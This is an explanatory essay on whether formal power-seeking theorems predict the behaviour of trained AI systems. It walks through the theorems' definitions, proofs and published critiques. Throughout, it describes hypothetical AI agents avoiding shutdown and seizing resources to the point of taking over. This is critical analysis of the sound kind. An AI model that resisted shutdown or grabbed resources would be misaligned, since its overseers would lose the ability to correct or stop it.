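# Do Formal Power-Seeking Theorems Apply to Trained AI Systems?

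## How results about ideal agents are used to predict trained ones

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about idealised decision-makers. Roughly, they show that in many simple environments, and for most possible reward functions, an agent that maximises its reward perfectly will avoid shutdown and keep its options open. AI safety researchers cite the theorems as evidence about neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a definition of perfect choice. They disagree about how strong that evidence is.

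### The informal claim

The idea is older than the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) illustrated the point with a chess-playing robot. If the robot picks its actions by how much chess they lead to, letting someone unplug it scores very badly, because it would then play no more chess. The robot will therefore act to prevent this, although nobody gave it survival as a goal.

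Omohundro added that it made no difference whether engineers built the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He did require the system to take whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Much of the later argument is about whether trained networks meet that requirement.

The usual form of the idea is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. It holds that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates include survival, stable goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Most of these are forms of power, as Tarsney observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), so people often shorten the thesis to "AI systems will seek power by default".

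In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the thesis's inference that because power would help with many goals, agents with those goals will pursue it. The conclusion is harder to establish than the premise because agents usually care about several things at once. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

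For years the case rested on examples like the chess robot. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the existing arguments "purely philosophical" and noted that some people found them obvious and others preposterous. The critic Waser had argued that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour, because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals. A formal model would at least show what each side had to assume.

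Their own model divides the universe into separate regions, and its agent picks the best strategy available across all of them. In the toy version, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its goal is to end up with as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If one region counts for nothing and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one, to get energy for flipping bits in the other regions.

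Alexander Turner told the podcast AXRP that he came to the question after designing a penalty that discourages an artificial agent from changing its ability to achieve a set of randomly generated goals. The penalty could make an agent go around a box that it might otherwise push irreversibly into a corner, even though nobody had specified that the box mattered. Turner had no formal explanation of why protecting random goals should protect the things people care about. Intuitively, an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together (a dead agent can achieve none of them), and he wrote his next paper to find out what about the structure of the world makes this so. That paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), reached its published form in 2021, and most later theorems build on it.

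### States, rewards and optimal policies

Turner and colleagues use the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of choice over time in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A goal is specified by assigning each state a number, called its reward.

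Suppose a robot has three states: Desk, Workshop and Off. From Desk it can stay, go to Workshop or switch itself off. From Workshop it can stay or return to Desk. Off is a terminal state, which in the 2021 formalism leads only back to itself, so the robot stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "at Desk, go to Workshop; at Workshop, stay". To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each would bring, giving later rewards less weight. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted reward is

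R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Let Desk be worth 0, Workshop 2 and Off 1, with γ = 0.9. Starting from Desk, the policy of going to Workshop and staying there earns 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18. Switching off earns 9. Shuttling between the two rooms earns about 9.5, and staying at Desk earns nothing. Going to Workshop and staying is therefore the optimal policy, meaning that no other policy beats it. (In environments with chance, one compares expected totals.)

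The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Because the robot can reach any state in one step and remain there, its optimal policy is always to settle in the state with reward 2. That state is Off in two of the six cases, and Desk or Workshop in the other four. So the optimal policy keeps the robot running in four of the six cases, even though running itself isn't rewarded, because the robot is on in two of the three states.

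In this small world, the discount rate changes the totals but not which policy is optimal. It can change the optimal policy when the good states are further away. Suppose the rewards are the original ones, but Workshop is three steps from Desk instead of one, with no reward on the way. At γ = 0.9, going to Workshop is still optimal. At γ = 0.5, the optimal policy is to switch off at once, because the larger reward at Workshop is discounted too heavily by the time the robot arrives.

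None of this arithmetic involves learning. A policy is "optimal" if no other possible policy ranks higher, regardless of how a robot would come to have it.

### How developers train a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on many adjustable numbers, called weights. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) models training as two successive stages, which still broadly describes how developers build language models.

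The first stage is pretraining. The network receives some text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The training program measures the error against what actually came next and computes the gradient, which gives how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. After a vast number of these updates, the network is good at continuing almost any kind of text.

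The second stage is reinforcement learning. The network produces whole answers or sequences of actions, which receive a score, called the reward, from a human rater, a second network trained to predict raters' judgments, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. In policy-gradient methods, the training program again adjusts the weights, making actions that preceded high scores more likely and those that preceded low scores less likely. In the simplest case, developers then freeze the weights and release the system.

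The trained network does have a policy in the MDP sense, since it assigns probabilities to outputs given an input. But reward plays a different role in training than in the robot example. The robot's rewards determine, by definition, which policy is best in every state, including states the robot never visits. In training, the program computes a reward only for outputs the network actually produced, and the reward sets the size and direction of a weight update. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) note in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that reward shapes how the network generalises but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations.

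### The inference in five steps

People nonetheless reason from optimal policies to trained systems, some more carefully than others. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance proposal, cites the 2021 result in a section on why capable systems develop self-preservation goals, alongside claims about deception during training and resistance to shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more cautious. It describes power-seeking as proved or measured in the few settings where that is possible, calls it an open empirical question whether today's leading systems internally represent shutdown as a cost, and cites Turner's own later warnings against moving from optimal to trained policies.

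Turner and colleagues made the move themselves in 2021, as a conjecture. They imagined an intelligent real-world agent that "optimizes average reward for some objective" and suggested that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. The quoted phrase takes for granted much of what someone would have to show about a trained system. Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

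1. Most reward functions make power-seeking optimal.
2. "Most" gives a probability for the objectives that systems actually have.
3. Trained systems pursue such an objective.
4. They pursue it well enough to behave like optimal policies.
5. The formal environment matches the real one.

The theorems establish step 1 only for environments with particular symmetries and only for a technical sense of "power", which is close to the average value an agent could attain across many goals.

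Step 2 uses a count of reward assignments to predict how a trained system will behave. In the robot example, four of the six assignments favour staying on. We can conclude that a real robot has a two-in-three chance of avoiding shutdown only if we assume that its designers were equally likely to end up with any of the six. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad objects that the model doesn't describe how an agent acquires its values, so we can't use it to tell which values an agent might easily have had.

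Even if the reward function were known, step 3 would remain open, because a trained agent may not learn to optimise the reward used in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give this as one reason why the earlier theorems don't immediately apply to trained agents. A network might have learned some other goal, or nothing that should be called a goal. Ngo and colleagues count a network as having goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. When they wrote, it was an open question how far networks without an explicit planning component do this.

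Benson-Tilsen and Soares give reasons to doubt step 4 in their own paper. They write that assuming perfect maximisation comes close to assuming omniscience, and that their model may have little bearing on what a limited algorithm will find. Turner and colleagues also caution that "learned policies are rarely optimal". The argument for step 4 is that training is meant to improve policies, so more capable systems should come closer to the ideal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the example of a strong chess program. A weaker player can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win. The example supports step 4 only if the program is trying to win, and for a trained network, that assumption is step 3.

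Step 5 depends partly on how one models the task. The 2021 theorems assume a finite set of states and an agent that can see which state it is in, but Turner and colleagues note that in many real tasks the agent cannot see the whole state. The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the modeller splits the robot's Off state into two terminal states, "off at the desk" and "off in the cupboard", both reachable from Desk, there are as many ways to be off as on. Only half of the ways to assign four distinct rewards then favour staying on, even though the physical robot can be exactly the same.

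The inference doesn't require every step to hold fully. A system could be far from optimal in general and still make the one choice that matters, whether to permit its own shutdown, as an optimal policy would. But even if all five steps held, they would establish only a tendency to preserve options and avoid shutdown, which is less than many readers conclude from them. Thorstad points out that this tendency is still some way short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity.

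### The main formal results

Later authors have mostly tried to avoid the weaker steps by proving results about agents that are suboptimal, whose goals come from training, or whose choices fit a more general model than an MDP.

- 2016: Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that a perfect maximiser will take resources from a region it is indifferent to whenever they allow a better outcome elsewhere.
- 2021: Turner and colleagues prove that, in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, when only long-run average reward counts, to avoid shutdown.
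- 2022: Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with "retargetability", a condition on how a decision procedure's choices shift when one permutes its inputs.
- 2023: Krakovna and Kramar prove that most goals consistent with an agent's training behaviour favour avoiding shutdown in a sufficiently new situation, under several simplifying assumptions.
- 2025: Tarsney proves that power is a convergent goal in a general model of sequential choice, but that it often fails to rank an agent's options unless one knows something about the agent's final goals.

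## What the theorems mean by power

The theorems define power as a number for each state of a Markov decision process. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), an early draft of the 2021 paper, starts from the informal idea that power is the ability to achieve goals in general. Turner makes this idea exact by averaging over goals. A state's POWER is roughly how well the best policy for a reward function would do from that state, averaged over randomly chosen reward functions.

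### The formula

Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. For a reward function R, let V*(s, γ) be the discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state s. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D.

The agent collects R(s), the reward for the present state, whatever it does next, so Turner and colleagues subtract it. This leaves the future rewards, γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, whose weights add up to γ/(1 − γ). That total is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so without a correction the score would grow without limit as γ approached 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1 and turns the score into an average reward per step. In the robot example, the best policy from Desk earned 18 at γ = 0.9, and Desk itself was worth 0, so the average is (18 − 0)/9 = 2, which is the reward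 the robot gets at each step in Workshop. POWER is the average of this figure over all the reward functions in D.

The main example in the 2021 paper has a start state from which the agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. It can't leave a room once inside. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The shutdown state is terminal, so its POWER is the average of a single random reward, which is 1/2.

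The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay indefinitely. Under the best policy, the agent goes to whichever is worth more, so it gets the larger of two random numbers. The larger number is below x only if both are, which has probability x², so its average is 2/3. With n lasting options, all one step away, the POWER is n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

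Options that are further away also count for less. Turner's draft compares a state with two lasting options one step away to a state with three that the agent can reach only after first waiting a step. The first state has a POWER of 2/3 at any discount rate γ. The second has a POWER of (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, because the agent has no choice about the first step's reward. If γ is below 2/3, meaning the agent is less patient, the state with fewer options has more POWER, and if γ is above 2/3, the state with three does.

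All these figures depend on D. Suppose D contains only one reward function, which gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else. The shutdown state then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible score, and so does the start state, which is one step away from it. Every state inside the two rooms has a POWER of 0, because an agent that has entered a room can never reach shutdown. So a state's POWER is defined only once we specify which goals the agent might have and how likely each one is.

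In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) call this kind of power "goal agnostic" and point out that the probabilities are the observer's. Someone who doesn't know what an agent wants can still judge that it is well placed to get it, which is useful for forecasting. But the agent has its own goal and no reason to care about the observer's probabilities, so it may have no use for options that would only serve other goals.

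### When the optimal action has less POWER

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average. Turner and colleagues show that optimal policies need not seek POWER, using a small environment in which the agent can go north or north-east. With uniform random rewards and γ approaching 1, north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and north-east to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but north is optimal for only one third of reward functions.

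Three rooms with one-way doors can produce these numbers. Suppose one door leads from room A to room B, another leads from B to room C, and the agent can stay in any room indefinitely. It starts outside and can enter at A or at B. From A it can end up in any of the three rooms, so A's POWER is 3/4. From B it can end up in only two, so B's POWER is 2/3. But entering at A is optimal only if A is the best room, which happens one time in three. If B or C is the best room, going through A makes the agent arrive a step later.

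Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, while the chance that an action is optimal behaves more like a median. In the three rooms, a very patient agent loses almost nothing from a one-step delay, so the delay hardly lowers A's mean. But a policy that accepts an avoidable loss, however small, isn't optimal.

The example doesn't refute the theorems, because Turner and colleagues prove their claims about optimal actions separately from their claims about POWER. The two kinds of claim agree at an irreversible fork, where each action leads to its own set of lasting outcomes and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common. The three rooms aren't such a fork, because the agent can reach B and C whichever door it uses.

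### Power over people

The formula refers to no one except the agent. Any people in the environment appear only as part of the rule that determines which state comes next, so an agent alone on an island could have a great deal of POWER.

The usual fear is that AI will gain what Levinstein and Rushing call resource control power, the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour. Gaining one of the two kinds of power does not always mean gaining the other. The president of the United States controls more resources than almost anyone, but the job would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Staying alive is useful for far more goals than being president is.

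Levinstein and Rushing do expect capable agents to seek a third kind of power, which they call goal robust. An agent has this power when it can achieve one particular goal whatever happens. A chess player seeks it by taking control of the centre before having a definite plan for checkmate. Whether seeking it leads an agent to take control of resources depends on the agent's goal and abilities. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems would cross the street for ten million dollars, but might not spend years getting rich.

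Turner and colleagues write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. In earlier experiments, an agent designed to reduce a human player's options behaved as an adversary, and agents designed to increase a person's options were helpful, but the designers had made the human's options part of the agent's goal. For agents in general, Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture, which they describe as an extrapolation from their results, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment.

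Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "premise shifting", meaning that the theorems support a different premise from the one a prediction of catastrophe needs. In Thorstad's view, shutdown avoidance matters at a later stage of the argument. It would explain why people couldn't turn off a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system was trying to do so.

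In the 2026 version, Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, both to use them and to stop people from using them against it. Thorstad replies, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people might remove some of the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. An agent can also value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is to argue that seeking POWER is dangerous in itself. But POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent could want to be well placed to benefit humanity or save the whales.

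Thorstad's point about how strongly an agent values its options has less force against the perfect maximisers in the theorems. A perfect maximiser takes any step that raises its expected reward, however slightly, unless it would have to give up something it values more. This is why the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model burned nearly every bit in the region it was indifferent to. Whether such an agent would choose to disempower people depends on how much weight its reward function gives to what they would lose. The theorems don't establish that weight, so premise shifting remains a sound objection to citing them as proof that AI systems will disempower people.

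### Competition for shared resources

The best reply is that resources are limited. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if instrumental convergence holds for future AI agents and people have misspecified the agents' objectives, the agents will compete with people and take resources from them. In an example Turner takes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI trying to maximise its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computing equipment. The AI has no ill will towards anyone and may correctly predict that people would object, but any resources it left for other purposes would lower its chance of finding a proof.

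Seeking POWER could in this way lead an AI to gain power over people even if it has no goal concerning them. For this to happen, the AI has to want the same resources that people need, it has to keep benefiting from more of them, and taking them has to work better than trading for them. Levinstein and Rushing doubt that these conditions would generally hold. An AI without a body might want people around to do physical work for it. An AI that wanted computing power for a very long time might prefer a healthy economy that keeps making and improving chips over a stockpile of silicon and captured factories. But they think a takeover could be among the best plans available if the AI needed huge amounts of some material that people also need, or if it saw people as a threat to its survival. They put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity at 25%.

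Some experimental evidence suggests that conflict can arise in this way. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) and the other posts in the series *Experiments in instrumental convergence* extend POWER to simulated worlds with more than one agent, to investigate whether AIs that learn faster than humans would compete with us by default. Their method distinguishes whether two agents have similar final goals from whether they value the same situations along the way. According to the series' *Summary of the sequence*, agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete unless the experimenters deliberately aligned those goals.

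Harris describes the result as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", at least in the settings tested. Unlike the single-agent theorems, it shows agents coming into conflict although their final goals didn't set them against each other. But the finding concerns how agents tend to value situations on average, and competing for a better position is much less than permanently disempowering a rival. The experimenters also chose how closely the agents' goals were related, which is one of the main things in dispute for a real AI system. In reply to a commenter, Harris agreed that the human–AI set-up is a useful model of the limit case but not really of the transition towards it.

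## What the symmetry theorems prove, and under what conditions

A state's POWER depends on which reward functions one averages over. Turner and colleagues deal with this by taking any reward function and rearranging its rewards among states. Their theorems compare how many of these rearrangements favour one action with how many favour another.

### Counting rearrangements

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes:

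| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two arrangements favour death and four favour survival, just as four of the six favoured keeping the robot running. Any three unequal utilities would give the same split.

The set of all rearrangements of a reward function is called its orbit. The orbit in the table has six members. If a reward function gives every state the same reward, its orbit has only one member, since moving the rewards around changes nothing. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, and each member is the result of applying one rearrangement to every reward function in the distribution.

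"Most" then has a technical meaning. Let f₁(D) and f₂(D) be two quantities that depend on a distribution D, such as the probability that going right is optimal and the probability that going left is. The statement f₁ ≥most f₂ means that for every D,

#{D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)}

where # means "the number of". This is weaker than the everyday word. Ties count for neither side, and an even split is enough, so if two doors lead to identical rooms, each door is ≥most the other. The two-to-one majority in the table is more than the 2021 definition requires (Turner and Tadepalli later proved larger majorities for cases where several different swaps work). The definition also counts every member of an orbit once, however likely or unlikely anyone would be to choose it as a goal.

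### Copies of options

Pac-Man's options here are just three outcomes, but in general an agent chooses between plans that pass through many states. The 2021 paper's main example, discussed above, has a start state, a shutdown state and two rooms. Each room has a doorway and two further states, R1 and R2 in the right room and L1 and L2 in the left. In the right room, the agent can stay in either R1 or R2 or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in L1, but from L2 it has to move back to L1.

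An agent that goes left has four possible plans, if it always does the same thing in the same state:

- go to L1 and stay there
- go to L1 and then alternate between L1 and L2
- go to L2, then to L1, and stay there
- go to L2 and then alternate.

An agent that goes right has the four matching plans and two more, because it can also go to R2, directly or through R1, and stay there.

Turner and colleagues describe each plan by a list of how often it visits each state, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in L1 and stays there makes 10 discounted visits to L1. If it alternates between L1 and L2, it makes about 5.3 visits to L1 and 4.7 to L2. Multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and summing over the states gives the plan's discounted reward. The set of lists available from a state s, written F(s), therefore fully describes the agent's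 options there.

One set of lists "contains a copy" of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every list in the second set into a list in the first. In the example, we can swap the two doorways with each other, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2. This turns the four left-hand plans into four of the six right-hand plans. No swap works in the other direction, because the six right-hand plans would remain different from each other and there are only four left-hand plans.

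### The swapping argument

The proof uses this swap, φ, to pair reward functions. Let R be any reward function and φ·R the same function after the swap. Left(R) and Right(R) are the best discounted rewards the agent can get by going left and right, respectively.

1. Every left-hand plan has a copy on the right, and the swap moves the rewards to match. So Right(φ·R) ≥ Left(R).
2. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so the same reasoning starting from φ·R gives Right(R) ≥ Left(φ·R).
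3. Suppose that going left is strictly better under R. Then Right(φ·R) ≥ Left(R) > Right(R) ≥ Left(φ·R), so going right is strictly better under φ·R.
4. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap. Each member of the orbit that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, and at least as many members favour right as left.

The swap doesn't change the reward for shutdown, so if going left was better than shutting down under the original rewards, going right is better than shutting down under the swapped rewards.

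Going right can be optimal for more than half of the reward functions because, for some of them, it is optimal both before and after the swap. Suppose R2 is worth 3, L1 is worth 2, everything else is worth 0, and γ = 0.9. Going right is optimal. After the swap, L2 is worth 3 and R1 is worth 2, but the agent can be in L2 only every other step, so it still does better by going right and staying in R1.

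Even so, the result only compares going right with going left. With uniform random rewards and γ very close to 1, going right is optimal for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%. Going right is therefore optimal for less than half of reward functions, which isn't "most" in the ordinary sense.

### Results for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 concerns POWER. Let F_nd(s′) be the lists in F(s′) that are uniquely best for at least one reward function and discount rate. (Alternating between R1 and R2 never is, because staying in the better of the two is at least as good.) If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1,

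POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s′, γ).

In the example, R1 therefore tends to have more POWER than L1, and L1 tends to have more than shutdown. Turner and colleagues point out that these comparisons hold only in pairs. The members of an orbit for which L1 has more POWER than shutdown need not be the same ones for which R1 has more than L1, so the proposition doesn't show that the whole ranking holds for most members.

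Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Let a and a′ be two actions available in state s, and suppose the plans that begin with a contain a copy of the plans that begin with a′. The proposition has two parts, each with a further condition:

- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a tends to lead to states with at least as much POWER: E[POWER_D(s_a, γ)] ≥most E[POWER_D(s_a′, γ)], where s_a is the state that follows a and E is the average over chance.
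- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions in s (or an equivalent action), then a tends to be optimal at least as often: P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a′, γ), where P_D is the probability that the action is optimal for a reward function drawn from D.

Both propositions have a stricter version. If the larger set has a spare plan, such as going straight to R2 and staying there, that is uniquely best for some reward function, then the reverse ≥most statement is false. This guarantees a strict majority in at least one orbit, but not necessarily in every orbit.

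### Results for average reward only

Turner and colleagues call the symmetries these propositions need "hard-to-satisfy", because a copied plan has to match the original step by step. Their other main results apply to agents that maximise only their long-run average reward. Anything that happens for a limited time doesn't affect that average, so only the final pattern of behaviour has to match. In the example, the patterns that can be uniquely best from the start state are staying in L1, alternating between L1 and L2, staying in R1, staying in R2, and staying shut down.

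Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns, A and B. Suppose A contains a copy of B, and no state that appears in A or B also appears in any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then

P_D(A, average) ≥most P_D(B, average),

where P_D(A, average) is the probability that some policy with the highest average reward ends up in a pattern in A.

Corollary 6.14 is the result about shutdown. Suppose the agent can reach a state x for certain and stay there, and can do the same with at least one other state. Then

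P_D(every pattern except staying in x, average) ≥most P_D(staying in x, average).

The corollary holds for any state x where the agent can settle, including R1. It shows, for example, that a robot tends not to idle forever in one particular spot, although it may well pass through that spot. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that tends not to end up there also tends not to enter it at all.

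The 2021 paper applies this to the real Pac-Man maze, where Pac-Man dies if he goes left but can reach thousands of other long-run patterns if he doesn't. The "game over" state records where everything was when the game ended, so dying later in another part of the maze counts as a different outcome. The corollary therefore shows that he tends to avoid this particular death, which is a weaker result than a general tendency to stay alive.

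Results for average reward don't automatically carry over to an agent that discounts. Suppose a corridor of two states leads from the start to both rooms, and one state has a reward of −1 while all the others have 0. At any discount rate below 1, shutting down is the only optimal choice in the two arrangements with the −1 in the corridor, and entering the corridor is the only optimal choice in the one arrangement with the −1 on shutdown. Both choices are optimal in all the others, so shutdown is strictly better in twice as many arrangements in this orbit as staying on. If only average reward counts, a single bad step in the corridor doesn't matter, so staying on is strictly better in one arrangement and shutdown in none.

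Thorstad restates the theorems and applies the result for every discount rate to shutdown as well. In the two-room example, that result's condition fails for shutdown, because every plan that enters a room first spends a step in the doorway, and no swap of states turns "shut down at once" into such a plan. Turner and colleagues show that if an action seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1, it also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

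### Reversible actions and overlapping options

Going into one of the two rooms rules out the other, so the options being compared don't overlap. Reversible actions can make options overlap. The robot from the earlier example can go from Desk to Workshop and back, so it can be at Desk either after going to Workshop or by staying where it is. The second part of Proposition 6.9 therefore doesn't apply to its choice between Workshop and Off. Corollary 6.14 still applies, because the robot can settle in any of its three states. It implies that a robot that maximises average reward will tend to avoid Off.

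In *All of Ofer's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts on the Alignment Forum, Ofer objects to a summary of the theorems according to which most of the orbit favours one action over another if it leaves more options. The summary left out the requirement that the options be separate. On the EA Forum, Ofer also argued that the theorems may not apply in states with reversible actions, or more generally where the agent can go round in cycles, and that the 2021 paper didn't reasonably explain this.

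Overlap between options can reverse the conclusion, as it did for the three rooms with one-way doors. In a similar example from Ofer, a car on a one-way street can stay where it is or drive on, and the last place on the street stands for shutdown. From most places, a car that discounts future reward very little usually does best to drive on, although staying put seeks more POWER. Turner replied that with average reward the car still tends to end up somewhere other than the last place. Both are right, as a street with five places shows. Each of the first three moves towards shutdown is optimal more often than not, but driving all the way to the last place is optimal only one time in five.

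Turner and Ofer also disagreed about a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, since breaking it removes options. Ofer pointed out that swapping "intact" with "broken" in every state turns any reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours breaking it. Many other reward functions are indifferent to whether the vase is broken. Turner answered that the claim was only about breaking the vase immediately, because a robot that leaves it intact can still break it later.

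Turner's narrower claim holds if breaking the vase doesn't otherwise change how the robot can move. In that case, every plan that starts by breaking the vase has a matching plan that leaves it intact, and waiting adds the option of breaking it later. But reward functions under which breaking and waiting are equally good count as ties, so the result is only that waiting is better under at least half of the others, which is a much weaker tendency than "avoids breaking the vase" suggests.

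### Randomness

The theorems allow for chance, but copies have to match exactly, including the probabilities. Suppose Pac-Man can no longer be certain which fruit he gets. He can die, or he can pick one of two gambles: a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, or the reverse. He still has two ways to survive and one way to die, but dying is a certain outcome and both ways to survive are gambles, so no relabelling turns dying into either of them.

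Survival is still best in four of the six arrangements when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, but death is best in four when they are 10, 9 and 0. When death is worth 9, Pac-Man does better by dying, because the most he can expect from a gamble is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Counting options is therefore not enough without the exact-copy condition.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the similarity required by Theorem 6.13 hard to achieve. Ofer went further and argued that the theorems generally don't apply to environments that involve chance. For example, in a version of Pac-Man where a ghost always moves at random, the ghost's position is part of the state, so Pac-Man can't be sure of staying in any one state while he is alive. Corollary 6.14 therefore doesn't apply to the states in which he is alive.

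Turner responded that the theorems should almost hold in environments that almost have the right symmetries. The fruit example gives this some support. If the gambles are 99% to 1%, survival is best in four of the six arrangements unless the middle utility is above 9.9. But Turner only sketched an argument, and the 2021 paper lists "almost similar" sets of options as future work.

Turner's more general answer to Ofer was that the theorems hold for every finite MDP that meets the formal conditions. That is correct, but it leaves open how many interesting environments meet them. Turner thought most of the environments people have in mind do, and gave tic-tac-toe, the room with the vase and the game SafeLife as examples, though SafeLife needed "a bit of squinting". Ofer didn't think the paper supported a claim that broad.

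### How the modeller draws the environment

Splitting the robot's Off state in two was enough to remove the majority for staying on. Thorstad goes further and replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In the two-room example, a Dreamland of three states is enough to contain a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. Proposition 6.9 then implies that, at every discount rate, entering Dreamland tends to be optimal at least as often as entering a room. If the agent does nothing of consequence in Dreamland, entering it is effectively the same as being switched off.

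Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents really would go to Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. If they would treat Dreamland's states as much the same, and so no more attractive than a single shutdown state, then the number of states on each side isn't a good guide to what agents will do, and the original argument about shutdown has the same weakness. The second option is more plausible, since relabelling a shutdown state as many states shouldn't change what a robot does. The theorems can therefore support a prediction only if the modeller's states correspond to differences that the agent's goal might depend on.

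Ofer made a similar point by adding a complete log of the agent's past actions to each state. A switched-off robot then keeps reaching new states, because the log still records choices that no longer have any effect. Under independent random rewards, every state has the same POWER. Turner agreed that most reward functions over such states wouldn't favour any particular kind of action, but replied that the goals people might give an agent are far more structured than random preferences over logs. This is reasonable, but it relies on information about which goals are likely, which the orbit counts don't provide.

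Ofer's broader complaint was that readers must work through about twenty definitions to understand what the theorems prove, while the title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* can suggest that they prove a central argument for AI risk. Turner and colleagues reject that reading in their conclusion, writing that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They still expected the key conclusions to generalise beyond optimal policies in finite MDPs.

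## Whether "most reward functions" is a probability

Using the theorems to make a prediction requires turning a count of reward functions into a probability, but the proofs don't establish how likely any member of an orbit is to be a real system's goal.

### From a count to a probability

Turner and colleagues compare the count to an election in which each member of an orbit has one vote. In a footnote, they acknowledge that this weights every member equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. They treat equal weighting as a default, writing that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when the theorems' conditions hold. But they accept that what we know about designers' intentions is prior information.

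The gap is clearest when the reward function is known. The theorems still apply, as Turner and colleagues point out, but they only describe rearranged versions of that function. If a robot's reward is highest when it is off, and it can switch off at once, shutdown is optimal with certainty, however many rearrangements make staying on optimal.

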